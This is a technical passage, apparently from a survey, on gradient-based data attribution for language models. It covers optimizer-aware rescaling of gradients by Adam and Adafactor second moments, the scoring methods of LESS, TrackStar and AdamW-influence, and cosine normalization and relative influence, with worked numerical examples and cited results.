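One reason to rescale gradients this way is to match the updates made in training. Akyürek and colleagues introduced the correction to fact tracing in 2022 by rescaling TracIn's gradients with Adafactor's accumulators. Without the rescaling, mean reciprocal rank fell by 0.07 for the pretrained model and by 0.04 for the fine-tuned one. The 0.04 drop is within its margin of error, but the fine-tuned model's recall@10 fell by a clearer 0.11. These tests ranked only shortlists of candidates.

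Later work supports the principle that the formula should match the optimizer. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that methods which follow the course of training are accurate only when they assume the optimizer that trained the model. But this principle does not lead to the formula above. An optimizer rescales the training document's gradient when it takes a step, and that step does not use the query's gradient, so matching the optimizer justifies dividing by $\sqrt V$ only once, on the document's side.

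Chang and colleagues divide both gradients, and they give a second reason, which is curvature. In TRAK, the gradient autocorrelation matrix $R$ stands in for the Hessian. Without projection, its diagonal entry for parameter $i$ is

$$R_{ii}=\sum_m g_{m,i}^2\approx N\,V_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of documents. If one keeps only the diagonal, the score becomes

$$g_q^{\top}\,\text{diag}(R)^{-1}g_m\approx\frac1N\sum_i\frac{g_{q,i}\,g_{m,i}}{V_i}.$$

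The factor $1/N$ is the same for every document, so it does not affect the ranking. Dividing both gradients by $\sqrt V$ is therefore a diagonal Gauss-Newton correction that applies the square root of the inverse to each gradient.

A choice between two tokens shows why squared gradients can stand in for curvature. Let the model give the first token probability $p$, and let $f$ be the difference between the two logits. The second derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ is $p(1-p)$. The first derivative has size $1-p$ when the first token comes next and size $p$ when the second does. If the tokens really occur with the model's probabilities, the average squared derivative is

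$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

which equals the second derivative. For a whole network, the approximation also ignores the curvature of the logits as functions of the parameters, and it uses the tokens in the training text in place of tokens drawn from the model's predictions.

The diagonal also leaves out correlations between parameters. If two parameters always have the same gradient, a match between query and document counts twice, and only the full matrix $R$ can correct for that.

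### The optimizer's V is an approximation too

*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) examines how Adam's $V$ differs from the quantity the curvature argument calls for, which is the average squared gradient of individual examples. Adam averages the gradients in a batch and then squares the result, so opposite gradients cancel. Two documents with gradients $+3$ and $-3$ have an average squared gradient of 9, but the square of their average is 0.

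If a parameter's gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across documents, its average square is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, whereas the square of the mean gradient over a batch of $B$ independent documents averages $\mu^2+\sigma^2/B$. When $\mu$ is zero for every parameter, $V$ is too small by a factor of $B$ everywhere, and the ranking stays the same. Otherwise the relative weights change. For example, two parameters with $\sigma=1$ and means of 0 and 0.1 have almost equal average squared gradients, 1.00 and 1.01. But with batches of 1,024 documents, the size that Chang and colleagues used, the second parameter's $V$ is about 11 times as large, so it gets about an eleventh of the weight. The distortion should shrink towards the end of training, as the mean gradients approach zero.

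$V$ also contains gradients from earlier versions of the model. Shazeer and Stern checked how closely it tracked the current gradients by computing their ratio to $\sqrt V$ while training a translation model. The ratio should stay close to 1, and it did with $\beta_2=0.9$, but it fluctuated considerably with $\beta_2=0.999$.

These differences may be tolerable in practice. Li and colleagues replaced the average squared gradient with Adam's $V$ in six existing applications, including merging fine-tuned models and pruning weights, and the results were about as good. Reading $V$ from disk took less than a second, while computing the average took up to 14 hours. Using $V$ could give worse results when fine-tuning had stopped before $V$ settled. None of the six applications was data attribution. Some depend only on which parameters rank highest, whereas an attribution score uses every value of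 $V$.

### Dividing before projecting

TRAK corrects gradients only after compressing them with random projection, which turns each entry into a random mixture of the gradients for all the parameters. Chang and colleagues divide by $\sqrt V$ before projecting, while each entry still corresponds to a single parameter.

In the example with $V=(100,1,1)$, suppose the projection adds the three entries with random signs, as in $g_1-g_2+g_3$. If the entries are uncorrelated, every such mixture has an average square of $100+1+1=102$. Dividing each projected number by its typical size would then divide them all by $\sqrt{102}$ and leave the ranking unchanged. The outlier is now part of every projected number, so rescaling the numbers individually can't remove it. $R$ can do more because it captures how the projected numbers vary together and can shrink the direction in which an outlier lies. But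 $R$ has far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters.

Dividing first also makes the projected scores less noisy. For a projection to $k$ numbers with normally distributed entries, the dot product of two projected vectors $x$ and $y$ scatters around its true value with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|x\|^2\|y\|^2+(x\cdot y)^2}{k}} .$$

For the query and document A, the noise level is $15.9/\sqrt k$ with the raw gradients and $1.6/\sqrt k$ after the division. The informative second parameter contributes 1 to the score in both cases, so the division makes its contribution about ten times larger relative to the noise.

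With a plain dot product, one could divide only the query by $V$ instead of dividing both the query and the documents by $\sqrt V$. The expected score would be the same, but the noise in B's score would be $30/\sqrt k$ instead of $5.8/\sqrt k$, because B's large first entry would go into the projection uncorrected. Any later normalization would also measure the documents' lengths on the wrong scale. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source implementation of TrackStar. The library's documentation, *Gradient Preprocessing*, accordingly tells users to apply the same $V$ to the query and the training documents.

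### A shortcut with Adafactor's row and column sums

Adafactor's form of $V$ makes it possible to divide each entry separately without forming a layer's full gradient matrix $G$, which two-sided projection was designed to avoid. Since $\sqrt{V_{ij}}=\sqrt{r_i}\sqrt{c_j}/\sqrt s$, one can divide the rows by $\sqrt{r_i}$ and the columns by $\sqrt{c_j}$. For example, if the typical gradients in a matrix of four weights are 20 and 2 in the first row and 10 and 1 in the second, dividing the rows by 2 and 1 and the columns by 10 and 1 brings all four to 1.

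With $D_r$ and $D_c$ as the diagonal matrices of the row and column sums, the projected gradient is

$$P_{\text{out}}\,\frac{G}{\sqrt V}\,P_{\text{in}}^{\top}=\sqrt s\,\sum_t\big(P_{\text{out}}D_r^{-1/2}\delta_t\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}D_c^{-1/2}x_t\big)^{\top}.$$

The program can therefore rescale the short vectors $\delta_t$ and $x_t$ without ever forming $G$. It can also build the rescaling into the two projection matrices once, so that the correction adds no computation per document.

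Adam's $V$ has a separate value for every weight and generally does not split this way, so Liu and colleagues' library has to recover the gradient's entries from the short vectors before it can apply Adam's scaling. For the 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, that means 67 million numbers per document, compared with 9 million for the short vectors of a 440-token passage.

The saving depends on the assumption that row and column sums describe $V$ well enough, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, also notes. Shazeer and Stern show that the reconstruction is exact when $V$ is the product of one row term and one column term. The reconstruction handles a column with usually large gradients well, but it misses a single unusual weight. If every entry of the large matrix has $V=1$ except for one with $V=100$, the reconstruction gives that entry about 1.03, so its gradient stays almost uncorrected.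 Chang and colleagues present the division as a way to correct individual outlier components, but with Adafactor's $V$ it mainly corrects outlying rows and columns. The same $V$ set the size of the model's training steps, so the approximation weakens only the curvature argument.

### When V is missing or unreliable

Most people who want to trace a public model's outputs cannot obtain its $V$. Li and colleagues note that developers rarely share optimizer states, and Quirke and colleagues point out that only the final checkpoint is accessible for models such as Llama and Qwen. Bergson can read $V$ from an Adam or Adafactor state, but only if someone saved it. People who fine-tune a model have a $V$, but it is estimated from the fine-tuning data and may work poorly for pretraining documents.

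The alternative is to estimate $V$ again by computing gradients on a sample of the training data. One version of Bergson, described on its *Gradient Preprocessing* page, takes a simple mean of squared gradients over 10,000 training items. This estimate uses the final parameters, and if it squares each document's gradient separately, it is closer to the diagonal of $R$ than the optimizer's own average is. However, it reflects the steps that trained the model less accurately. It also requires access to training data, which anyone searching a corpus needs anyway.

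Sampling gives poor estimates of $V$ for parameters whose gradients are rarely nonzero. If a parameter has a nonzero gradient on one passage in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 passages has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The estimate of $V$ is then zero, even though about 36,500 passages in the whole of C4 would affect that parameter. The optimizer's average can have a similar problem. With $\beta_2=0.999$, if a parameter's gradient stays at zero for 10,000 steps, its $V$ falls to 0.005% of its earlier value, and its next gradient counts about 150 times as much as before.

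When $V$ is tiny, one parameter can dominate the score. Suppose $V=10^{-12}$, and the query and a document both have a gradient of $10^{-4}$ for this parameter. Its contribution is $10^{-8}/10^{-12}=10{,}000$. The usual remedy is damping, which divides each gradient by $\sqrt V+\varepsilon$ instead of $\sqrt V$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ the contribution falls to 0.98, while $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ barely changes it. Too much damping undoes the correction. With $\varepsilon=100$ in the earlier example, all three parameters have nearly the same divisor, and B again scores 13 times as high as A.

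The right value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the gradients and on whether $\varepsilon$ is added before or after taking the square root. Some implementations use $\sqrt{V+\varepsilon}$. For a parameter with $V=0$, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ inside the root has the same effect as adding $10^{-3}$ after it. Quirke and colleagues call this constant a sensitive setting in their GPT-2 fine-tuning experiments.

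Estimates from very small samples can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using one training image per class. On three datasets, the second moments from these few images were smaller overall than those from the full training set, so the rescaled gradients were about three times too long. This ruined training with Adam. In attribution, an error by the same factor for every parameter would not change the ranking, but errors that differ between parameters could. Adafactor's form offers some protection because each row or column sum pools thousands of weights and is less noisy than a separate estimate for each weight.

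## Scoring the update that Adam would make

Matching the optimizer, unlike correcting for curvature, requires dividing only the document's gradient by $\sqrt V$. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived such a score to choose fine-tuning data for language models. Several methods from 2026 apply the same idea to every step of a training run.

### From Adam's step to a score

The first-order estimate $g_q\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$ works for any small move of the parameters, not only for an SGD step. Adam first mixes the document's gradient $g$ into its two running averages, $m$ for the gradients and $v$ for their squares:

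$$m'=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v'=\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2 .$$

It then moves each parameter by

$$\theta'-\theta=-\eta\,\Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m'}{\sqrt{v'}+\varepsilon}.$$

Both averages start at zero and are too small early in training, so at step $t$ Adam also divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$. This bias correction multiplies $\Gamma$ by nearly the same number for every parameter. Putting the move into the first-order estimate gives

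$$L(q,\theta')-L(q,\theta)\approx-\eta\;g_q\cdot\Gamma .$$

The document's score is therefore $g_q\cdot\Gamma$, with the query's gradient left raw.

With momentum ignored and $v$ fixed at $V$, $\Gamma$ is proportional to $g/\sqrt V$, and each product of gradient entries is divided by $\sqrt V$ instead of $V$. The earlier example had $V=(100,1,1)$, a query with gradient $(5,1,0)$, a relevant document A with gradient $(2,1,0.2)$ and a long, irrelevant document B with gradient $(30,0,4)$. The last column below gives the first parameter's share of the variance in scores between unrelated texts.

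| Score | A | B | First parameter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | 11 | 150 | 99.98% |
| One side divided by $\sqrt V$ | 2 | 15 | 98% |
| Both sides divided by $\sqrt V$ | 1.1 | 1.5 | 33% |

The one-sided score removes only part of the first parameter's dominance. LESS also divides both vectors by their lengths, but B still scores higher, 0.59 to 0.38, because the query's first entry remains 5.

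Ranking B above A is correct if the aim is to predict the effect of one more training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no momentum, a step on B would lower the query's loss by about 0.015 and a step on A by about 0.002. Adam would move the first parameter three times its usual distance in a step on B, and the query's loss is sensitive to that parameter. The two-sided score instead approximates the influence function, the effect of giving the document slightly more weight. The extra weight would hardly move the first parameter, because its large $V$ stands for steep curvature.

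The two scores also respond differently to a change of units. Suppose someone rewrites the network so that one parameter is ten times as large and its gradients are a tenth as large. The parameter's $V$ falls by a factor of 100, which leaves its contribution to the two-sided score unchanged but cuts its contribution to the one-sided score to a tenth. Adam's training steps depend on the units in the same way, so a score meant to predict them should change too. The one-sided score is also closer in form to the one-step tail-patch score, although Chang and colleagues divide both sides.

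### What momentum does to the ranking

Adam's update contains more than the document's own gradient. Take one parameter with $m=0.05$ and $v=0.01$, the usual settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, and no bias correction. A document with gradient $+0.2$ gives

$$\Gamma=\frac{0.9\cdot0.05+0.1\cdot0.2}{\sqrt{0.999\cdot0.01+0.001\cdot0.04}}=\frac{0.065}{0.100}\approx0.65 .$$

A document with gradient $-0.2$ gives an update of $0.025/0.100\approx0.25$. SGD would move the parameter in opposite directions for these two documents, but Adam moves it in the same direction because past batches contribute 0.45 to each update, while the documents contribute only $+0.2$ and $-0.2$.

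With $v$ fixed at $V$, the score splits into two parts:

$$g_q\cdot\Gamma=\beta_1\,g_q\cdot\frac{m}{\sqrt V}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_q\cdot\frac{g}{\sqrt V}.$$

The first part does not depend on the document, so for a given query and checkpoint it adds the same number to every score and cannot change the ranking. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) drops it for this reason when comparing candidates for the same training step. However, it can change the signs of the scores. If the query's gradient is 1 in the example, both documents get positive scores, even though the second document's own gradient would raise the query's loss. A method that separates proponents from opponents by sign should therefore leave out the shared part.

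The shared part can also change a ranking by cosine, which LESS uses. Let the query's gradient be $(1,0)$, and let two documents contribute $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ to the update. Without momentum, their cosines with the query are 1 and 0.71. If momentum adds $(0,-1)$ to both, the updates become $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the cosines swap. Both documents' dot products with the query are 1 with or without momentum.

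How much this matters depends on how similar the documents' gradients are. If they were independent with mean zero, averaging over batches of 128 examples, the size Xia and colleagues used, would cancel most of the momentum, leaving its contribution to the update about a fifth the size of a single document's. But where most documents push a parameter in the same direction, their gradients don't cancel, and the update favors what they share because past gradients get a weight of 0.9 and the new one gets 0.1.

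Scoring documents at different training steps can also change their ranking, because momentum differs between steps. Part of a document's score then depends on which batches came before it.

### How LESS selects training data

Xia and colleagues wanted to pick, from about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples, those that would most improve a model on a given task. The simpler formula would have been exact to first order if they had trained with SGD, but SGD produced worse models. Training on a random quarter of the data with SGD gave an average score of 44.0 over three benchmarks, compared with 46.9 with Adam.

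Adam's rule creates a circular problem, since $m$ and $v$ depend on the training data and the training data is what the method is supposed to choose. LESS gets around this with a short preliminary run:

1. It fine-tunes the model on a random 5% of the data for four passes, or epochs, and saves a checkpoint after each one. To save computation it uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For Llama-2-7B these hold 135 million parameters, less than 2% of the model.
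2. At each of the four checkpoints, it computes $\Gamma$ for every one of the 270,000 examples and compresses it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
3. It computes raw gradients for a few examples of the target task, averages them within each subtask and compresses them with the same projection.
4. It scores every training example against every subtask, keeps the example's highest score and selects the top 5% of examples for the final training run.

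With $P$ as the projection and $\bar\eta_i$ as the average learning rate in epoch $i$, the score in step 4 is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(P\,g_q(\theta_i),\,P\,\Gamma(\theta_i)\big).$$

Averaging the learning rate over the epoch keeps an example from scoring highly only because it comes up early, when the rate is higher. The second step took 48 hours on one A100 GPU and produced a 17.7-gigabyte index. Selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute.

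The short preliminary run also affects the scaling. LESS treats each document as if it were a whole batch and adds its squared gradient to $v$. A single document's gradient is typically much larger than a batch's average gradient, and after the first epoch $v$ has accumulated over only about 105 steps. If gradients were independent with mean zero, the document's own contribution to $v'$ would be slightly larger than that of all earlier batches together after the first epoch, and about a third as large after the fourth. LESS therefore shrinks the largest entries of each gradient more than dividing by a fixed $\sqrt V$ would, which moves the update some way towards the gradient's sign.

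Xia and colleagues compared three ways of representing the training example: its raw gradient (SGD), the sign of each gradient entry (SignGD) and Adam's update. SignGD is a natural candidate because Adam's first step, when its averages contain only one gradient, has the same size for every parameter. For this comparison, they ran the preliminary training on all the data instead of 5% of it. The table shows how well Llama-2-7B performed after training on the selected examples.

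| Benchmark | Random | SGD | SignGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 50.9 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 52.7 | 58.1 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 38.9 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| Average | 46.0 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

Selecting by raw gradients gains 3.7 points over random selection, and using Adam's update adds another 0.8, which is within the variation between runs. On TydiQA, raw gradients did slightly better than Adam's update. In a separate test of projection sizes, a single run with what appears to be the same Adam configuration averaged 49.7, the same as the SGD result. The difference between SignGD and the other two is larger, which suggests that the sizes of gradient entries carry useful information that is lost when only their signs are kept.

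Other choices mattered at least as much as the optimizer correction. With the default 5% for the preliminary run, the Adam version averaged 49.3, and with one checkpoint instead of four it averaged 47.8. Without a preliminary run, selecting data with gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average of 46.2, hardly better than random selection. This test used the SGD formula because the optimizer state from Llama's pretraining was unavailable, so the low score could be due to the missing state, the missing training, or both.

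These results are also about selecting data for a future model. An example can be useful for training that future model without having influenced any output of the model that computed the scores.

### Following a removed example through training

A more direct test is to remove an example from training and check whether the formula predicts the change in the query's loss. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* does this by leaving one example out of the single batch that used it and replaying the rest of the training run with the same batches.

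To predict this change, a method has to follow the missing example's effect through all the later steps. For SGD, an older formula estimates the rise in the query's loss as

$$\eta_{s}\;g_q(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\,g(\theta_{s}),$$

where $s$ is the step that used the example, $T$ is the end of training and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $t$. The product describes how later training shrinks or enlarges the initial shift in the parameters. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step leaves 80% of the shift, so about 11% remains after ten steps.

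Under Adam, removing an example also changes $m$ and $v$, which each carry the effect into later steps. With $\beta_1=0.9$, only 10% of a gradient's total weight applies in the step that computes it, and the rest is spread over the following steps. The method AdamW-influence tracks the changes in the parameters, $m$ and $v$ together. AdamW is the common variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The table compares the method's predictions with the measured changes using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they agree completely.

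| Model and training text | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The optimizer-aware formula was better in every setting, including two small digit-recognition networks. This is much stronger evidence for following Adam's rule than the 0.8 points in LESS, because the test measures the quantity the formulas predict.

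However, the learning rate mattered about as much as the optimizer. On Llama, the SGD formula at the lowest learning rate beat AdamW-influence at the highest, 0.330 to 0.276. Both formulas treat each step as linear, and the resulting error grows with step size and accumulates over the remaining training steps. On one of the digit networks, this accounted for most of the error that remained after correcting for the optimizer mismatch. The mismatch made up a larger share of the total error at low learning rates and near the end of training.

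The same work also varied how many future steps a score covers when selecting data during training. Scores covering only a few steps often worked as well as or better than scores covering the rest of training. So using a single step, as LESS does, may do little harm, at least for choosing data.

### Adding up contributions during training

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2026) computes Adam-aware scores while the model trains. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's result among its members by giving each member its average contribution over all the subgroups it could join. Computing it for training data would normally require retraining on a huge number of subsets. The in-run version treats each training step as a separate game between the examples in the batch and adds up the results. Under SGD, and to first order, the examples in a batch do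 not affect one another's contributions, so each example's share at a step is proportional to $g_q\cdot g$, the same quantity TracIn adds up.

Ding and colleagues replace $g$ with Adam's update, then simplify the formula to the two parts described above, one from momentum and one from the document's own gradient divided by $\sqrt v$. The second part needs no separate Adam update for each example, which makes the method fast. Training GPT-2 with scoring on ran at 95% of normal speed, compared with 28% when computing a separate update for each example.

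These methods keep Adam's momentum term in the score. The term is the same for every example in a batch but differs between batches, so it can affect a ranking of the whole training set. It is also doubtful as a measure of what an example contributed, because comparing a step that includes the example with one that leaves it out would cancel the momentum, which is in both.

Before this simplification, the scores correlated above 0.99 with the loss changes from actual one-step Adam updates. The simplified scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the full formula, but only 0.75 in a test on the first ten training steps, when updates are larger than later ones. These tests confirm the algebra for single steps but don't show how much of an example's effect lasts until the end of training. It is also unclear how much better the Adam formula is than the SGD formula, since the paper gives the SGD formula's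 correlation as 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different places.

A retrieval test shows the practical difference more clearly. Ding and colleagues trained DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, on WikiText-2 and had another model rewrite training sentences. For each rewritten sentence, they recorded the original's rank among about 1,000 training examples, where 1 is best.

| Rewritten sentence | BM25 | SGD formula | Adam formula |
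|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened or lightly edited | 1.0 | 166.4 | 3.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1.4 | 150.0 | 6.6 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 169.8 | 192.6 | 96.6 |
| Same topic, different facts | 328.4 | 233.0 | 69.4 |

The SGD formula ranked the source of a nearly identical sentence 166th on average, as one would expect if a few large gradients dominated its scores. The Adam formula found most of these sources and also did better than keyword search when few words matched. In the last row, however, the query no longer means the same thing as the original, so it isn't clear that the original should rank high.

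Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by repeated retraining, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimizer. Some of the disagreement could be noise in the estimates, and comparing two Adam runs would show how much.

### From training runs to a single checkpoint

AdamW-influence and the in-run scores use the parameters and optimizer state from the step at which the model saw each document. An index built from the final model uses one set of parameters and one $V$ for all documents, whenever they appeared in training, so these results don't directly support dividing by $\sqrt V$ in such an index.

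Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of method against the same retraining runs. They trained three models for 16 AdamW steps on 512 short sequences, then retrained them without each of 50 sequences in turn and measured the effect on 64 queries. TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, used the final checkpoint. AdamW-influence followed the training run, in most cases using only a random subset of gradient entries. Adam's rule, like the division by $\sqrt V$, must be applied before any random projection. Keeping a random subset of the original entries makes projection unnecessary.

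| Model | TrackStar | AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | AdamW-influence, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.523 | 0.762 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.332 | 0.639 | out of memory |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.374 | 0.633 | out of memory |

Some of the gap comes from timing. The learning rate rose at the start of these runs and then fell steadily, so a sequence used near the peak could have ten times the effect of an equally relevant one used near the end. AdamW-influence accounts for this, but TrackStar cannot. TrackStar also divides both gradients, applies the matrix $R$ and normalizes lengths. Its lower correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether one-sided or two-sided division is better. A direct test would score the same final checkpoint with raw, one-sided and two-sided gradients and compare all three with retraining, but Liu and colleagues did not include one.

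Following the whole run is not yet practical for pretraining. Storing $m$ and $v$ for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 64 gigabytes per step at four bytes per number, or 6,400 terabytes for 100,000 steps. Even with 16 steps and 1.5 billion parameters, the full version of AdamW-influence did not fit on a GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory. LESS is a compromise that uses four checkpoints and the optimizer state saved at each.

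### Optimizers that do not scale each parameter

Some newer optimizers keep no second-moment estimate, so there is no $\sqrt V$ to divide by. Fan and colleagues studied optimizer-aware scores for these optimizers. They built on OPUS, a 2026 method that selects pretraining data with scores for AdamW and Muon. At every training step they drew twice as many sequences as the batch needed, scored each by how well its update matched the gradient on a set of target tasks, and trained on a half chosen to favor high scores. A second term in the score penalized sequences that resembled others already in the batch.

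Lion, one of these optimizers, moves every parameter by the same distance and uses only the sign of $0.9m+0.1g$. In the momentum example above, this sum is 0.065 for one document and 0.025 for the other. Both are positive, so Lion takes the same step for both documents and their exact scores are equal. Fan and colleagues prove that the differences between exact scores shrink rapidly as momentum comes to dominate.

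In the experiments, they replaced the exact score with a simpler one that multiplies each gradient entry by the sign of the momentum. This substitute is seriously flawed as a measure of influence because it reverses an entry's sign wherever the momentum is negative, so a document that agrees with the target gradient there gets a lower score. Selection hardly helped Lion, changing the loss on the target tasks by less than 0.02 at either model size, but the substitute may be the reason.

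Muon works on whole weight matrices. It takes the matrix of momentum values, keeps its directions and sets all its singular values, the factors by which it stretches those directions, to 1. If the momentum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

In the example, Muon's update is the identity matrix. A document that adds 1 to the upper-left entry changes only a stretching factor, so the update stays the same and the document's score is zero for every query. Only documents that would rotate the directions get a nonzero score. In practice, Fan and colleagues used a rule that takes less compute, which rescales the document's gradient by the inverse of the momentum's stretching factors. Here it divides the first column by 10 and the second by 0.1, so the same document gets a nonzero update and can get a nonzero score, even though it would not change Muon's update.

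They then trained with one optimizer and scored with another's rule. AdamW's rule selected the best data whether the model was trained with AdamW or Muon. With Muon training, even raw gradients did better than the Muon rule. Each result comes from a single run on a model of at most 720 million parameters, and the Muon rule was only an approximation. The experiment also measures which data improves a model, not which score best predicts a document's effect. Still, dividing by $\sqrt V$ helped even though Muon does no such division, which fits the view that the rescaling does more than imitate the training step. Muon does not record $V$, the average of squared gradients, for its weight matrices, so anyone scoring documents this way must track it separately.

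## Normalizing gradients to unit length

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ puts the parameters on a common scale, but one document's whole gradient can still be much larger than another's. This is partly why the long, irrelevant document B kept outscoring the relevant document A in the earlier example. Many methods for language models therefore also divide each gradient by its norm, which turns the dot product into a cosine:

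$$\cos(g_q,g_m)=\frac{g_q\cdot g_m}{\|g_q\|\,\|g_m\|}.$$

### How text length changes the norm

A document's gradient is the sum or the average of its tokens' gradients, depending on the method. Suppose each token's gradient consists of a part with norm 1 that all the tokens share, perhaps because of the topic, and independent noise with a norm of about 10. Combining the tokens cancels some of the noise but none of the shared part, so for a text of $T$ tokens, the typical norm is $\sqrt{T^2+100\,T}$ for the sum and $\sqrt{1+100/T}$ for the average.

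| Text | Norm of the sum | Norm of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 33 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,049 | 1.05 |

Summing the loss over tokens makes the long text's gradient 32 times as large as the short text's, while averaging makes the short text's gradient three times as large as the long text's. Ranking by dot product therefore favors long texts when the loss is summed and short texts when it is averaged, regardless of their content.

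Both biases occur in practice. Xia and colleagues averaged the gradient over the tokens of the answer and found that longer answers had much smaller gradients. The norm of Adam's update also fell with length, so the optimizer correction did not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues summed the token gradients, and without normalization their search of C4 often returned long, irrelevant passages. The noise model above comes from Xia and colleagues, who doubt its assumption of independence because the tokens of a text are related. The model explains the direction of the two biases but not their exact size.

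Cosine similarity removes both effects. Summing the token losses instead of averaging them multiplies the gradient by $T$, the number of tokens, and dividing by the norm cancels that factor. In LESS the cancellation is only approximate, because Adam's update is not exactly proportional to the gradient.

Large norms also amplify the noise from random projection. With 65,536 projected dimensions and a query gradient of norm 1, the score of an unrelated document has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $\|g_m\|/256$. For an unrelated document with norm 100, the standard deviation is 0.39, so projection noise alone would rank about a fifth of such documents above a relevant one with norm 1 and a cosine of 0.3. After normalization, the standard deviation is about 0.004 for every document.

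The first-order formula correctly includes the differences in norm, as Xia and colleagues point out. A short text moves the model further in a single step if training averages the loss within each text, and a long text does if training averages over all the tokens in a batch. The dot product can therefore be accurate for one step and still produce a ranking that is useless for finding relevant documents.

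### The cosines of documents A and B

The query's gradient was $(5,1,0)$, A's was $(2,1,0.2)$, B's was $(30,0,4)$, and $V$ was $(100,1,1)$. Dividing by the norms gives these cosines:

| Gradients | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.961 | 0.972 |
| Only the document's side divided by $\sqrt V$ | 0.377 | 0.588 |
| Both sides divided by $\sqrt V$ | 0.947 | 0.268 |

Of these three scalings, only the two-sided one ranks A first. The first parameter dominates all three raw gradients, so they point in nearly the same direction and both cosines are close to 1. Normalization cannot correct this distorted direction because it changes only a gradient's length. With one-sided scaling, the query still points mostly along the first parameter, which favors B.

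Dividing both sides changes the query to $(0.5,1,0)$, A to $(0.2,1,0.2)$ and B to $(3,0,4)$. B's dot product is still higher, 1.5 to 1.1, but only because its norm is 5 while A's is 1.04, so this example needs both corrections. The example is invented, and real gradients may need one correction more than the other.

*Influcoder* (2026) trains a text encoder to reproduce gradient-based rankings, with the cosine of raw gradients as the target. It uses the cosine to avoid over-weighting samples with large gradients, and leaves out the inverse Hessian because estimating it can be unstable. It also excludes the embedding and output layers, which it describes as noisy. This may remove some dominant parameters, but the cosine does not reduce the influence of those that remain.

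### Relative influence

The cosine has a more principled justification than removing length bias. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) addresses a problem with influence functions in classifiers, where the same few mislabeled or unusual training examples came out as most influential for many different predictions. Such examples have large gradients and affect nearly everything the model does. *RelatIF* therefore ranks examples by how much they change the query's loss for a fixed amount of change to the model as a whole.

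Give document $m$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The parameters shift by $-\varepsilon F^{-1}g_m$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $g_zg_z^{\top}$ over outputs $z$ drawn from the model's own predictions. It stands in for the Hessian here. The loss on any $z$ then changes by $-\varepsilon\,g_z^{\top}F^{-1}g_m$. Squaring this change, so that rises and falls do not cancel, and averaging over $z$ gives

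$$\varepsilon^2\,g_m^{\top}F^{-1}\,\mathbb E[g_zg_z^{\top}]\,F^{-1}g_m=\varepsilon^2\,g_m^{\top}F^{-1}g_m ,$$

because the expectation is $F$ itself. If this average may not exceed $\delta^2$, the largest weight that document $m$ can have is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{g_m^{\top}F^{-1}g_m}} .$$

With this weight, the query's loss falls by

$$\delta\,\frac{g_q^{\top}F^{-1}g_m}{\sqrt{g_m^{\top}F^{-1}g_m}}=\delta\,\|u_q\|\cos(u_q,u_m),\qquad u=F^{-1/2}g .$$

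For a given query, $\delta$ and $\|u_q\|$ are the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on the cosine of the curvature-corrected gradients. Barshan and colleagues call this ℓ-relative influence, after the loss $\ell$. Chang and colleagues cite it to justify normalizing gradients in TrackStar, although the equivalence holds only to the extent that $V$ and $R$ approximate $F$.

In the example, let $F$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $V$, and let $\delta=1$. A can then have a weight of 0.96 and B only 0.20, because B disturbs the rest of the model more. The query's loss falls by 1.06 with A and by 0.30 with B.

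Barshan and colleagues also derive a variant, θ-relative influence, which limits the distance the parameters move instead of the change in loss. Its score is

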